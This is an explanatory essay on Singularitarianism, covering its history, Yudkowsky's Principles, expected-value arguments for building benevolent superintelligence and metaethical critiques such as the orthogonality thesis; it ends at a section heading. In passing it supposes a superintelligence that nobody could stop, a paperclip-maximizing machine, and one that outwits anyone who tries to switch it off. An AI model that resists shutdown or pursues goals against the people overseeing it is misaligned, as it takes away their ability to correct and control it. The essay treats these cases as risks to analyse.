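# Singularitarianism: the argument that building benevolent superintelligence does the most good

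## What is Singularitarianism?

Singularitarianism is the view that people should use technology to create minds more intelligent than any human, because such minds, if they are benevolent, would do more good than anything else people could work for. Its adherents call the creation of those minds the Singularity. The view took shape around 2000 on the mailing lists of transhumanists, who hoped that science would carry humans past the limits of their biology. Its principal author was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American theorist of artificial intelligence. He later opposed building superintelligence (a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field), but his early texts remain the main source for the case for building it.

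The word has covered three claims that are easy to confuse: that greater-than-human intelligence is possible, that it is desirable, and that one should act to bring it about. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) reserved the name "Singularitarian" for someone who thinks the creation of such intelligence desirable "and who works to that end". This definition excludes a computer scientist who expects machines to overtake people but dreads it, as well as one who looks forward to it but spends her career on malaria. Gordon Worley likewise wrote in *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* that a person can think the Singularity will occur without being a Singularitarian.

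Rapid progress in AI makes it more likely that somebody can build a superintelligence, but it does not show whether the result would be good, let alone whether one more person's help would make a difference.

### Good's machine and Vinge's essay

The idea is older than the movement. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough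 to tell us how to keep it under control". Everything else depends on that condition, but Good gave it only half a sentence. The paper's abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good thus had both the hope and the urgency of the later Singularitarians.

The name came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist. In a 2001 interview quoted by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he recalled first speaking of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He wrote a 900-word piece about it for the magazine *Omni* in 1983 and a longer essay, *Technological Singularity*, in 1993, after NASA asked him for a talk. The essay takes up Good's argument and adds other routes to superhuman intelligence. Large computer networks might "wake up", links between brains and computers might become so close that their users count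 as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. Vinge held that superhuman intelligence is the essence of the singularity, whichever route leads to it, and that without it technical progress would only produce riches that nobody could properly absorb. He also held that forecasting fails once such intelligence exists, since people cannot work out what minds beyond their own would do.

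### The word, from 1991 to 2005

The *Lexicon of Terms*, a glossary of coinages from the Extropians (a strongly individualist branch of transhumanism), credits Mark Plus with coining "Singularitarian" in 1991 to mean "one who believes the concept of a Singularity". Plus did little with the word. In a later remark preserved on the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky said that when he decided to build a movement, he asked Plus for ownership of the word, received it, and defined it to involve activism.

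Yudkowsky's reason was that believing something about the future does not change it. In a mailing-list exchange of September 2000, while others debated whether "Singularians" might be a better name, he objected that what mattered was the physical event, not the idea of it or the people who promoted that idea. In *The Plan to Singularity* he had already sketched a complete path to the event and declared that he intended to spend his life making it real. According to a note added to that document, much of it became obsolete in July 2000 with the creation of the Singularity Institute, which he co-founded to pursue the goal and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The word caught on in the circle where it began. When Max More (2001), the philosopher who led the Extropians, updated his glossary that December, he listed "singularitarian" among the obvious terms he had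 not yet added.

*The Singularity Is Near*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), brought the word to a much larger public and broadened its meaning. The book, which has a chapter titled "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", applies the word to anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it implies for his or her own life. This requires more than belief, but it doesn't require donating money or writing code. Kurzweil defined the Singularity as a period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He based the forecast on exponential trends in information technology and expected human and machine intelligence to merge. His definition describes accelerating progress in general, whereas Vinge and Yudkowsky meant the creation of greater-than-human minds.

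The two senses have been confused ever since. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, published by Scientific American, the science journalist John Horgan admitted that an earlier interview had gone badly because he took Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil. The Singularity Institute launched an annual Singularity Summit with Kurzweil in 2006, and a separate Singularity University, also linked to Kurzweil, opened in 2009. Yet *The Singularity Wars*, a retrospective on the two organizations, concluded that they had almost nothing in common but the word "Singularity". LessWrong's wiki entry *Singularitarianism* notes that some people apply the term to anyone who predicts a Singularity, and that Yudkowsky once suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists call themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

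More recent usage has drifted back towards the 1991 meaning. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, a self-described singularitarian uses the word for a set of views about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI fundamentally different from today's narrow systems. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay on a label that two critics devised for a cluster of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley, defines a Singularitarian as anyone who expects people to build a smarter-than-human mind within the next few decades or so. That definition covers many people who do not want such a mind to be built, including those who campaign to prevent it.

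### The Singularitarian Principles

Yudkowsky dated the Principles 1 January 2000. By October he had conceded in another mailing-list message that they needed revision, and the version that circulates today is dated April 2001. He had first tried to write tests for membership exact enough to apply even to an AI that shared the goal, but most needed so many qualifications that they stopped being interesting. Four remained as definitions, while the other five principles describe what most Singularitarians think. A person can reject any of those five and still be a Singularitarian.

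| Principle | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity | Definitional | The goal is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, whatever one expects to follow from it. |
| Activism | Definitional | A Singularitarian acts to make the Singularity more likely; expecting it is not enough. |
| Ultratechnology | Definitional | The Singularity is a natural event that people cause by technology, and owes nothing to magic or destiny. |
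| Globalism | Definitional | The Singularity must be one for humanity at large, whose fate the Singularitarian is willing to share. |
| Apotheosis | Descriptive | The Singularity may open the way to endless life and endless growth for every human being. |
| Solidarity | Descriptive | The Singularity belongs to all of humanity and offers its best chance of survival. |
| Intelligence | Descriptive | Better minds find arguments that lesser minds miss, so intelligence deserves the last word. |
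| Independence | Descriptive | Each person holds the goal as his or her own, and nobody has authority over the rest. |
| Nonsuppression | Descriptive | Singularitarians do not use coercion to stop others from developing a technology. |

Some of these principles are less strict than they look. Activism comes in degrees. Yudkowsky scored helping when the occasion arises at 25 per cent, looking for occasions at 50, and planning and creating them at 80. He accepted that many people could only wait for now, as long as they were willing to help. Ultratechnology allows a religious motive, provided that religion stays out of the engineering. Independence was partly a guard against the accusation that Singularitarianism was a cult. When a correspondent proposed in September 2000 that believers call themselves "Eliezerarians", Yudkowsky replied, "This is not a cult", and said he had no authority over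 any other Singularitarian.

Globalism excludes some people who want a Singularity and work hard for one. For example, someone might believe that the first person to copy her mind into a computer will gain control of everything, and intend to be that person. She is trying to cause a Singularity, but Yudkowsky calls her a "posthumanist", not a Singularitarian. He compared the term to "libertarian". A libertarian wants liberty for a whole society, while someone who wants it only for himself could just as happily support a dictatorship with himself in charge. Similarly, the "Singularity" in "Singularitarian" means the event as the great majority of humanity would experience it.

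Yudkowsky allowed Singularitarians to have selfish motives, but not to exempt themselves from the common fate. A Singularitarian may seek godhood, if she believes that it will be open to everyone else. She may believe that the first group to build an AI will control the universe, if she would let a fellow Singularitarian build it instead. She may even believe that the Singularity will exterminate humanity, if she accepts that it will exterminate her too.

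The argument calls for benevolent superintelligence, but the four definitional Principles don't require the new minds to be kind. Yudkowsky even wrote, under Solidarity, that a Singularity certain to kill everyone might still be a goal for all humanity to share, if something better came of it. The requirement of benevolence came from other writing in the movement. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* set out to describe the design of a "Friendly" AI, whose goals are benevolent and remain so as it improves itself. Worley, who thought the chance of a bad outcome was high for the time being, gave the aim as a Singularity "as soon as possible and as safely as possible". He saw no conflict between speed and safety because he thought the research that brought the Singularity closer would also make it safer.

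The definition also leaves open whether working toward the Singularity is the best use of anyone's time, which is a much stronger claim than that the Singularity is desirable and worth working for. Yudkowsky assumed the stronger claim when he discussed how people should divide their efforts. He wrote that someone who expects the Singularity merely to end poverty and hunger should divide their efforts in about the same way as someone who expects a paradise for every human being. On this view, even the modest version is valuable enough to outrank the alternatives. Explaining such a ranking requires a few terms from decision theory and ethics.

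### Expected value, leverage and existential risk

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability. Leverage is how much good an extra unit of effort or money does compared with what it would do in other uses. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

Suppose that a donor has one million dollars. She can pay for a vaccination campaign that is certain to save 200 lives, or for a research project that lowers the probability of human extinction by one in ten million. Some eight billion people are alive, so the expected value of the project is

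8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 800 lives.

On these figures, a dollar given to the project saves four times as many lives in expectation as a dollar given to the campaign, although the project will almost certainly save nobody. If the donor also counts the people who would never be born after an extinction, the 800 becomes vastly larger with no change in the probability. But if the true reduction is one in a hundred million, the project saves only 80 lives in expectation, counting only people now alive, and the campaign is the better choice. The donor could not determine by experiment which of the two probabilities is right.

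Singularitarians argue that building a benevolent superintelligence would avert a loss. If the project succeeds, they also expect the superintelligence to cure the diseases and end the poverty that other donors spend their money fighting.

### The argument in full

The parts of the argument are scattered through the Principles and the FAQ, and neither sets it out step by step. Its conclusion is that working towards a benevolent superintelligence does more good than any other work. That conclusion depends on all of the following premises.

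1. Human technology can create minds far more intelligent than the best human minds.
2. There is a standard of good by which to judge what those minds bring about, and it is one that people have reason to accept.
3. People can build a superintelligence whose goals are benevolent by that standard and stay so as it improves itself.
4. Such a mind would solve, or go far towards solving, the problems that people now attack one at a time, and would lower the other existential risks.
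5. Expected value is the right measure for comparing projects, and by that measure the prize is larger than any rival's, even after a discount for the chance of failure.
6. People at work today can change the odds of a good outcome by enough that an added hour or dollar has more leverage here than anywhere else.
7. The best use of that influence is to help build a benevolent superintelligence, and to do so soon, rather than to delay or prevent the building of any superintelligence.

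## Why would creating smarter minds do more good than anything else?

Singularitarians gave four reasons for ranking work on smarter minds above all other work. First, greater intelligence would help with every human problem at once. Second, most other work can wait, because people will do it better once smarter minds exist. Third, humanity needs a superintelligence to protect it from weapons that somebody will otherwise build. Fourth, somebody will build a superintelligence sooner or later, so the most useful thing anyone can do is influence how it turns out. The early texts often combine these reasons, but the reasons rest on different premises and do not all support the same work.

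### One remedy for many problems

Singularitarians argue that creating a scientist better than any human would do more good than curing malaria, because such a scientist could help with malaria, cancer, war and poverty together. In their view, these problems all persist because people lack the knowledge or skill to end them, and intelligence produces both.

Yudkowsky argued for this in *The Power of Intelligence*, published by MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute). He asked readers to picture human ancestors five million years ago, without claws, armour or venom, and to consider how absurd it would have seemed that their descendants would alter DNA or walk on the Moon. Intelligence made all of this possible, and he wrote that this "one trick cured smallpox and built airplanes and cultivated wheat and tamed fire". People can imagine separate ways to cure smallpox and reach the Moon, but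 he thought they balk at a single way to do both because they forget that they already have one.

*What is the Singularity?* (2010) is an introduction that appears to be the Institute's own, although the blog that reposted it didn't name an author. It adds the feedback loop that Good had called an intelligence explosion. In this account, a single mind clearly beyond the human range could start the process, as a pebble starts an avalanche.

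The same text estimates how small the difference between an ordinary mind and a far more powerful one might be. Human and chimpanzee DNA are 98.4 per cent alike, so the two species differ at about 48 million of the human genome's three billion base pairs. At two bits per base pair, that is 96 million bits, or twelve million bytes. The extra "software" that turns a chimpanzee into a human being is at most that large. A difference with such a short description could still be hard to find.

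A machine might also think faster. Signals in the fastest human neurons travel at 150 metres a second, one two-millionth of the speed of light, and the introduction argued that speeding up thought a millionfold should be physically possible. A mind running at that rate would experience a year in 31 seconds, and the equivalent of all the time since Socrates in less than a day. The introduction still ranked speed well below quality of thought, which is harder to measure and argue about.

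In *Why the Fuss About Intelligence?*, part of a series for the magazine GOOD, Anissimov and Mijic listed the problems they expected smarter minds to solve, among them ageing, involuntary death, global inequality and war. They wrote that such a mind might not solve all of these, but they would bet on its doing "a much better job than we are", provided somebody put it to the task. Their own example of the power of intelligence, the millions of other species they said humans had driven extinct, shows why that condition matters.

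The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same case to an academic audience in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He found it hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve or at least help solve. He expected the first one to quickly develop any technology that people can now foresee, including space probes that copy themselves, an end to ageing and disease, and the revival of people frozen after death. He also repeated Good's remark that such a machine may be the last invention people need to make. That remark is the simplest form of the argument from leverage, because if a machine does all later research, the people who built it have contributed to every discovery that follows.

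The argument needs four premises:

- Human problems persist mainly because people lack the knowledge or skill to end them.
- Intelligence produces knowledge and skill.
- More intelligence than people have would produce more of both, in every field that matters.
- The new mind would apply itself to these problems and not to something else.

The Institute held the first premise in a strong form. Its essay *Why Work Toward the Singularity* claimed that even humans could probably solve the difficulties in question if they had hundreds of years to think. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, quoted the essay in *The Technium* and replied that thinking alone does not cure cancer.

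Even if all four premises are true, they show only that a benevolent superintelligence would be very valuable. How much good an extra hour or dollar does also depends on how much it helps to create one, and none of the premises is about that.

### Why other work could wait

If a superintelligence would do everything better, there is less reason to work on other things now. Worley wrote that Singularitarians therefore work only on the technologies that lead to the Singularity, and leave other advances, which will either become pointless or develop rapidly afterwards. Not everything has to happen today, he argued, "because it can be better done post Singularity". Similarly, the early motto of DeepMind, an AI company founded in London in 2010, was to solve intelligence first and then use it to solve everything else.

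To accept this argument, one must believe that superintelligence is near, that it will do the postponed work well, and that it could restore anything lost by waiting. The early Singularitarians thought it was near. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky aimed for 2005 to 2010, and Worley reported that every date Singularitarians gave was before about 2030.

The argument works much better against research that can wait than against aid that saves lives now. Suppose that a research programme will produce a treatment for dementia in forty years, and that a superintelligence would find one in twenty. The programme's treatment would then add nothing. But a child saved from malaria this year by a bed net could still be alive in twenty years to benefit from whatever the superintelligence does. The futurist Treder, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, made a related complaint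 when he called the relief of suffering today "every bit as important" as the pursuit of future technology.

Singularitarians could answer that people also die while they wait for a superintelligence. Yudkowsky wrote in the Principles that 150,000 people die every day, and that he was working to stop it. If a superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths, a year's delay would mean about 55 million more deaths. The Institute wrote on an early page of its website that its mission was to accelerate the Singularity to bring its benefits sooner, and that reaching it a few years earlier might save millions of people. By this reasoning, the malaria net still does good, but a project that hastens the Singularity may do more.

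Bostrom extended the idea of waiting from engineering to ethics. He argued that, to the extent that reasoning can answer moral questions, a superintelligence should answer them more accurately than people do, so people could leave many of them to it. He made an exception for the superintelligence's own highest goal, because its designers have to set that goal in advance and the entire future may depend on it.

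### A weapon or a mind

Under the Principle of Solidarity, Yudkowsky gave what he called "the survivalist reason" to be a Singularitarian. He wrote that sooner or later someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people can choose only which comes first. He preferred the superintelligence because "at least intelligence can have conscience".

The weapon he feared most was nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule and might copy themselves. He believed its development would inevitably lead to a very short global war, and he spoke of accelerating AI research to beat that "deadline".

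Slowing nanotechnology down could also gain time, but Yudkowsky rejected this under the Principle of Nonsuppression. He argued that a ban in the democracies would leave the work to rogue states or terrorists, that a law against one dangerous technology would make laws against AI more likely, and that AI might need hardware that only nanotechnology could supply. The survival argument depends heavily on these claims, because without them it supports delaying nanotechnology just as well as racing to build superintelligence.

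Bostrom gave a tighter version, which turns on the order in which the two technologies arrive. He gave no figures, but some made-up ones show how it works. Suppose that nanotechnology has a 20 per cent chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence a 30 per cent chance. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both dangers, and their chance of doing so is

0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can remove the danger from nanotechnology, so people face only the risk from superintelligence and have a 0.7 chance of surviving. This order is better whatever the percentages, as long as superintelligence is equally dangerous whether it comes first or second. But a rushed project may be less careful. If haste raises the risk from superintelligence from 30 per cent to more than 44 per cent, it would be better to let nanotechnology come first and take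 more time over superintelligence. Bostrom concluded that the overall risk seems lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He did not say how much speed to give up in exchange for more care.

Both versions assume that somebody will develop the weapon if nothing prevents it, that a superintelligence can arrive first, and that it would then keep the peace. Yudkowsky's version also requires superintelligence to be less dangerous than the weapon. He thought it was because a mind can have a conscience, but this does not show that a superintelligence will have one. He acknowledged elsewhere in the Principles that superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of people and might break them up for their atoms. Bostrom's version does not require superintelligence to be less dangerous, because he assumed that humanity will have to face it in any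 case.

### If it is coming anyway

Bostrom defended that assumption by arguing that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably develop it eventually, so people will probably have to take the gamble one day. Yudkowsky wrote that if humanity survives another thousand years, someone will build an AI or start altering human brains, whatever safeguards exist, and that given a million years, even evolution would produce a superintelligence.

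Even if the Singularity is inevitable, people could still have reason to act, because its outcome could be uncertain. In 1993, Vinge asked whether people could avoid the Singularity and, if not, whether they could guide it. Worley wrote that Singularitarians concentrate on making the Singularity safe, rather than merely making it happen, because they regard it as inevitable.

Bostrom argued that guidance might have an unusually large effect because the first superintelligence could be so powerful that nobody could stop it from achieving its highest goal, and it would not try to change that goal. He compared it to a friend who cares about you and wants to go on caring, and so does not try to become someone who wants to hurt you. Similarly, a machine with a clearly defined goal of friendliness would keep that goal, because abandoning it would make friendly outcomes less likely. If this is right,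 one choice by a few designers would have consequences that last indefinitely. The same reasoning applies to a mistaken choice, such as Bostrom's example of a machine whose highest goal is to manufacture paperclips.

This way of thinking attracted donors. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, explained his support in a statement that MIRI published, saying that "we have only one shot at getting the transition right". He added that nobody could overestimate the importance of MIRI's work. The second claim does not follow from the first, because a decision can matter enormously even if a particular organization has no influence over it.

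Even if superintelligence is inevitable, the argument for working on it holds only if the outcome depends on choices people make beforehand, somebody knows which choices improve it, and those who know reach the people who build the machine. An institute that solves the problem of benevolent goals has achieved little if another group builds superintelligence first and ignores its work.

Worley's claim that the Singularity is "inevitable" is also in tension with the Principle of Activism, since nobody can make a certain event more likely. But he reported that, if the Singularity had not happened by 2030, most Singularitarians would conclude that some disaster had probably prevented it. On that weaker reading of "inevitable", only a catastrophe could stop the Singularity, so activists can still work to prevent the catastrophe and make sure the machine is safe.

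### Speed or steering

Suppose an engineer discovers a technique that would bring superintelligence a year closer. She can publish it now, or keep it to herself and spend the year studying how to make sure such a mind has benevolent goals.

If she is moved by the thought that intelligence would work on all problems at once, she has a reason to publish, since waiting a year makes each of those problems last a year longer. The thought that other work can wait is also a reason to publish, since that work spends less time on hold if the machine exists sooner. If she mainly fears a superweapon, her decision depends on how near the weapon is. If it is fifty years off, spending a year on safety does little harm. If she believes that superintelligence is coming anyway, she should do the study, because somebody else will find the technique before long, but few people are working on the goals.

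The Institute moved from one end of this range to the other. It described itself as a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity" in a passage that a blogger copied into *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004). According to Wikipedia's article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the organization first aimed to accelerate AI and turned to its risks in 2005. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) gives its purpose as ensuring that advanced machine intelligence is beneficial. A year later Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), both on its staff, recommended ways to raise the odds of a controlled intelligence explosion relative to an uncontrolled one. By then the staff also considered the old website's talk of acceleration out of date. The Institute presented its work as exceptionally important throughout, but its main reason for thinking so changed.

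Companies that build AI have tended to keep both reasons. In a recent statement on superintelligence, Microsoft AI calls the benefit to humanity "enormous" and urges people to accelerate technology, while promising an approach that avoids the most extreme risks. The statement resembles Bostrom's 2003 formula and, like it, doesn't answer the engineer's question.

### A donor's choice

In *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*, Louie (2011) told potential donors that other projects on safe and ethical AI had neglected the question that mattered most, which was how to make sure that people gain from machines more intelligent than themselves.

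Suppose a donor has $100,000 to give to either AI research or a charity that distributes nets against malaria. If the nets save one life for every $5,000, giving to the charity would save 20 people. To choose the nets, she needs to believe that they prevent deaths from malaria and that the charity gets them to people who would otherwise go without. Researchers can check both beliefs by experiment and by counting.

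To choose AI research, she needs to believe much more, and those further beliefs depend on whether the research is meant to bring superintelligence sooner or to make it benevolent.

| Premise | To bring it sooner | To make it benevolent |
|---|---|---|
| People can build a superintelligence. | Needed | Needed |
| It will arrive in time for people now alive. | Needed | Needed, unless she also counts future people |
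| Somebody will build it whether or not she gives. | Not needed | Needed, unless her own side builds it |
| It will be benevolent. | Needed | Not needed, if its goals are still open to influence |
| It will put an end to most deaths. | Needed | Not needed, if the alternative is extinction |
| Her $100,000 changes the date or the odds, and for the better. | Needed | Needed |
| Expected value is the right guide, even when success is very unlikely. | Needed | Needed |

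*Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, an essay addressed to donors like her, supports the first premise with the example of an AI that started with only the rules of Go, chess or shogi and became superhuman at each within 24 hours. Its author saw no reason to think that humans have reached the highest possible intelligence. Later progress in AI has made this premise much easier to accept. Such evidence can also make it more plausible that superintelligence will arrive early, but it doesn't show whether the machine will be benevolent or whether the donor's money will make any difference.

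With 150,000 deaths a day, one person dies about every 0.6 seconds. If a superintelligence were certain to end those deaths, her gift would save as many people as the nets by bringing it twelve seconds closer. Suppose she is sceptical and gives each of the four other factual premises in the middle column only an even chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are. The chance that all four hold is then one in sixteen, and her gift has to bring the date forward by about three minutes.

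If superintelligence is certain to arrive within the lifetime of the eight billion people now alive, and will either serve them or kill them, research on benevolence would save 20 lives in expectation by improving the odds that it serves them by one in 400 million. If each of the first three premises has only an even chance of being true, the research would have to improve those odds by one in 50 million.

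The argument is most persuasive here, because even heavy doubts about whether superintelligence is possible, near or benevolent raise the target only from twelve seconds to three minutes. The comparison depends far more on the premise that her money changes anything, and the small size of the target does not support that premise. She cannot observe a change of three minutes or of one in 50 million, so she cannot learn from experience whether gifts like hers produce it. Her gift could also have no effect, if nobody uses the research, or do harm, if the research mostly helps a careless builder finish sooner.

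Some critics object to comparing the two gifts on one scale. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, argues that transhumanists rebranded their programme as a humanitarian effort to save lives so that it would look like an extension of ordinary aid. If she is right, the donor has a reason to distrust the people who supply the estimates, but would still have to decide whether the estimates are wrong.

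Singularitarians conclude that AI research does more good than any other cause, not just more than malaria nets. But the same arithmetic supports giving to prevent nuclear war or an engineered plague, since improving humanity's chance of survival by one in 400 million is worth 20 lives whatever the danger. To rank AI research above those causes, a donor has to believe either that her money improves the odds of survival more when spent on AI, or that a benevolent superintelligence would also reduce the other dangers and then cure malaria.

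## What does Singularitarianism mean by good?

Yudkowsky, who wrote most about what Singularitarians should mean by good, gave three answers between 1997 and 2004. He first thought that there might be an objective good, which a superintelligence would discover. He then offered endless growth for every human being as a provisional good, which he would give up if a higher one turned up. Finally, he proposed that the machine should do what a wiser humanity would want. These answers can conflict. For example, a machine that served an objective good under the first answer might kill the people whose wishes it would respect under the third.

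### Act as if something matters

In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos is to become or create its successors. He added that people then alive might live to see the ultimate ends of existence, whatever those are. He treated the meaning of life as the practical question of why to get up in the morning, and claimed that even an AI that started without any goals could arrive at one by reasoning.

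His argument for this had taken shape by 1997. Years later, he reconstructed it in the essay *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* in order to disown it. He warned there that he did not trust his memory and could not bear to reread his old writings, but a mailing-list message from February 1999 contains the same central step. The argument runs as follows.

1. Either some outcomes are objectively better than others, or none are.
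2. If none are, every choice has the same value, so this possibility cannot favour one choice over another.
3. People should therefore act as if some outcomes are objectively better, even if they doubt it.
4. People still disagree about which outcomes those are, so the question is probably too hard for them.
5. A superintelligence could answer the question and would then do what is right.
6. People should therefore build a superintelligence.

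The reasoning fits in a decision table. V is the value of a world in which a superintelligence pursues the objective good, and v is the smaller value of a world in which people keep guessing what that good is.

| | Something has objective value | Nothing has objective value |
|---|---|---|
| Build a superintelligence | V | 0 |
| Do not build one | v | 0 |

If p is the probability that something has objective value, the expected value of building is p × V and that of not building is p × v. The difference, p × (V − v), is positive for any p above zero. Someone who thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that something has objective value should therefore make the same choice as someone who is certain of it.

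Yudkowsky thought this also answered the objection that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity. He reasoned that if it did so because that was right, nobody could object, and that if nothing was right, building it was not wrong either.

In the 1999 message, Yudkowsky wrote the argument as a procedure for an AI with no initial goals. The AI considers the proposition that some goal has a nonzero value, and its negation. The negation cancels out of every comparison, so the AI can always "act as if" the proposition is true without believing it. An unknown goal gives little guidance, but Yudkowsky expected the AI to have a general rule that thinking about a goal helps to achieve it, so it would start by thinking about what the goal might be.

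The argument resembles Pascal's wager, which says that a person should believe in God because a believer loses little if God does not exist and gains everything if he does. A standard reply to Pascal is that some other god might punish the believer. Similarly, the objective good might be something that a superintelligence would ruin, such as a universe left untouched. Putting the larger value in the top row requires assuming that the machine would find the good and pursue it.

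### The column of zeros

The right-hand column contains two zeros only if people's own wishes don't count. Yudkowsky accepted that premise in February 1997. He called maximizing intrinsic value the only logical basis for a goal system, and wrote that "observer-arbitrary value", which depends on who is doing the valuing, was nothing to him.

One reason was his distrust of human desires. In a message quoted in *Singularity of another kind* (Hughes, 1998), he called the human goal system a legacy of hunter-gatherer tribes that serves evolution's goals, not people's own. He wrote that anyone who put survival first was only "embracing a set of genetic puppet strings".

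Evolution may well explain why parents love their children, but that does not make the love worthless or remove their reason to protect them. Another member of the mailing list, den Otter, made this point in 1999, arguing that emotions may be arbitrary adaptations and still be what gives life meaning. Yudkowsky disagreed, replying that even if he accepted den Otter's logic, emotions are only part of the mind, and his own life was as meaningful as den Otter's as long as he kept making choices. He defended his way of living, but he did not show that emotions have no value.

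The wager also allows only two possibilities, that everything has meaning or that nothing does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life*, most philosophers who write on the subject think meaning comes in degrees, so one period of a life can have more of it than another.

Once people's wishes count for something, the possibility that nothing has objective value no longer cancels. Suppose that building a superintelligence gains 10 units if there is an objective good, and loses 5 if there is none, because the machine then kills people who would rather live. If the chance of an objective good is 10 per cent, the expected value of building is

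0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5.

On these figures, building superintelligence is worthwhile only if the probability p that an objective good exists is greater than one in three. There is no agreed way to weigh objective value against what people merely want. But Yudkowsky's argument works for every p only if what people merely want counts for nothing relative to objective value.

He later criticized his own understanding of zero utility. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he admitted that he had thought of utility as a sort of stuff that outcomes contain, so that a meaningless life contained none. But expected-utility calculations depend only on the differences between outcomes. If every outcome were worth 100, that possibility would cancel out just as it would if every outcome were worth zero. The cancelling is therefore sound whenever all outcomes are equal, but it is a mistake to assume that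 they must be equal if none has objective value.

By January 2002, Yudkowsky had changed his approach to the question of life's meaning. He wrote that one first has to understand how evolution produced organisms that look for such a meaning instead of being content with their inbuilt goals. Until then, he thought, nobody could even say for certain that the question has no answer.

### Finding the good and acting on it

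Yudkowsky thought that if there is an objective good, a smarter mind would find it, because people keep discovering arguments that their ancestors missed. He wrote in the Principles that he would get everything wrong without what he had learned in the previous five years, and that at least as many fundamental arguments were still undiscovered. He added that anyone who argues against relying on intelligence has to admit that the same argument would have been beyond a Neanderthal.

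This is a good reason to listen to a better thinker, but a search also needs a test for what it is looking for. A computer can search for a proof in number theory because mathematicians can specify what a proof is. Nobody can yet specify the good in that way. The designers would have to build in some test, which would settle a large part of ethics before the search began. For instance, a machine built to look for whatever produces the most pleasure could become very good at finding it without ever learning whether pleasure is the right thing to look for.

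The young Yudkowsky avoided this difficulty by treating morality as a mystery. He grouped it with the mysteries of why anything exists and how conscious experience arises, and suspected that the solution required new physics, perhaps involving quantum mechanics and loops in time. He argued that the answers could not be complicated, so they had to lie outside what human minds can conceive. Because he believed he had shown that the meaningless case did not matter, he saw no need to define "meaning" or "intelligence" rigorously. He later concluded that nobody can make clever plans around a gap in their own understanding.

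There may also be some questions that no amount of reasoning can settle. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel called himself a huge fan of logic and science but thought some people overestimate the power and scope of rational thought.

Even a mind that knew the good might not care about it. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky argued against his earlier view that "should" is an essence with the power to move any mind that grasps it. He had assumed that whatever could move an arbitrary mind was what people mean by "right". But suppose a machine accepts an argument by setting one of its transistors to plus three volts. No law of physics prevents an engineer from building an almost identical machine with a hidden part that sets the same transistor to minus three volts at that moment, so that it rejects the argument. Whether an argument persuades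 therefore depends on the mind as well as the argument.

Bostrom named the general claim the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something a mind wants for its own sake. *General purpose intelligence* defends a version that excludes goals too complex to be feasible and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of being stupid. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely a given research programme is to produce a machine that cares only about paperclips.

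A moral realist, who thinks that some things are good or bad whatever anyone wants, can accept all of this, because moral truths could exist without motivating a machine. The conflict arises if the realist adds that nobody can truly understand that an act is right without being moved to do it. Some realists argue this way about suffering. They think that a mind that fully grasped another creature's pain would see that this pain matters as much as its own, and that ignoring it would be an error of perspective, like thinking that a mountain is small because it is far away. On this view, a machine that tortured animals to make paperclips would lack an important piece of knowledge, so it would not be fully intelligent.

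*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* sets aside the literature on moral realism, on the ground that observation cannot currently settle its disputes, and examines which systems of motivation could actually exist. It defines a goal informally, by behaviour. If an agent ends up making ice cream whatever its circumstances, ice cream is one of its goals.

This definition greatly weakens the realist's reply. Even if the ice-cream machine did not truly understand pain, it could still design factories, raise money and outwit anyone who tried to switch it off. It would be just as dangerous to the people in its way whether or not it counted as fully intelligent. To defend the 1997 argument, the realist would have to show that a machine cannot become this capable without also coming to understand pain and care about it. That is a claim about how abilities develop, and it does not follow from moral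 realism.

In the 1999 exchange, Bostrom suggested a design that didn't depend on who was right in this dispute. Designers could give the machine respect for human rights as a fundamental value and let it change its values once it was intelligent enough not to make stupid mistakes. The machine would still discover any objective morality that could motivate it, so this precaution gives up little if the 1997 argument is right, and it might save everyone if the argument is wrong. Yudkowsky replied that he would be happy with this as the rational outcome of the debate, but he worried that a conflict between built-in goals and goals the AI had reasoned its way to might drive the AI insane.

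### Endless growth and the Shiva-Singularity

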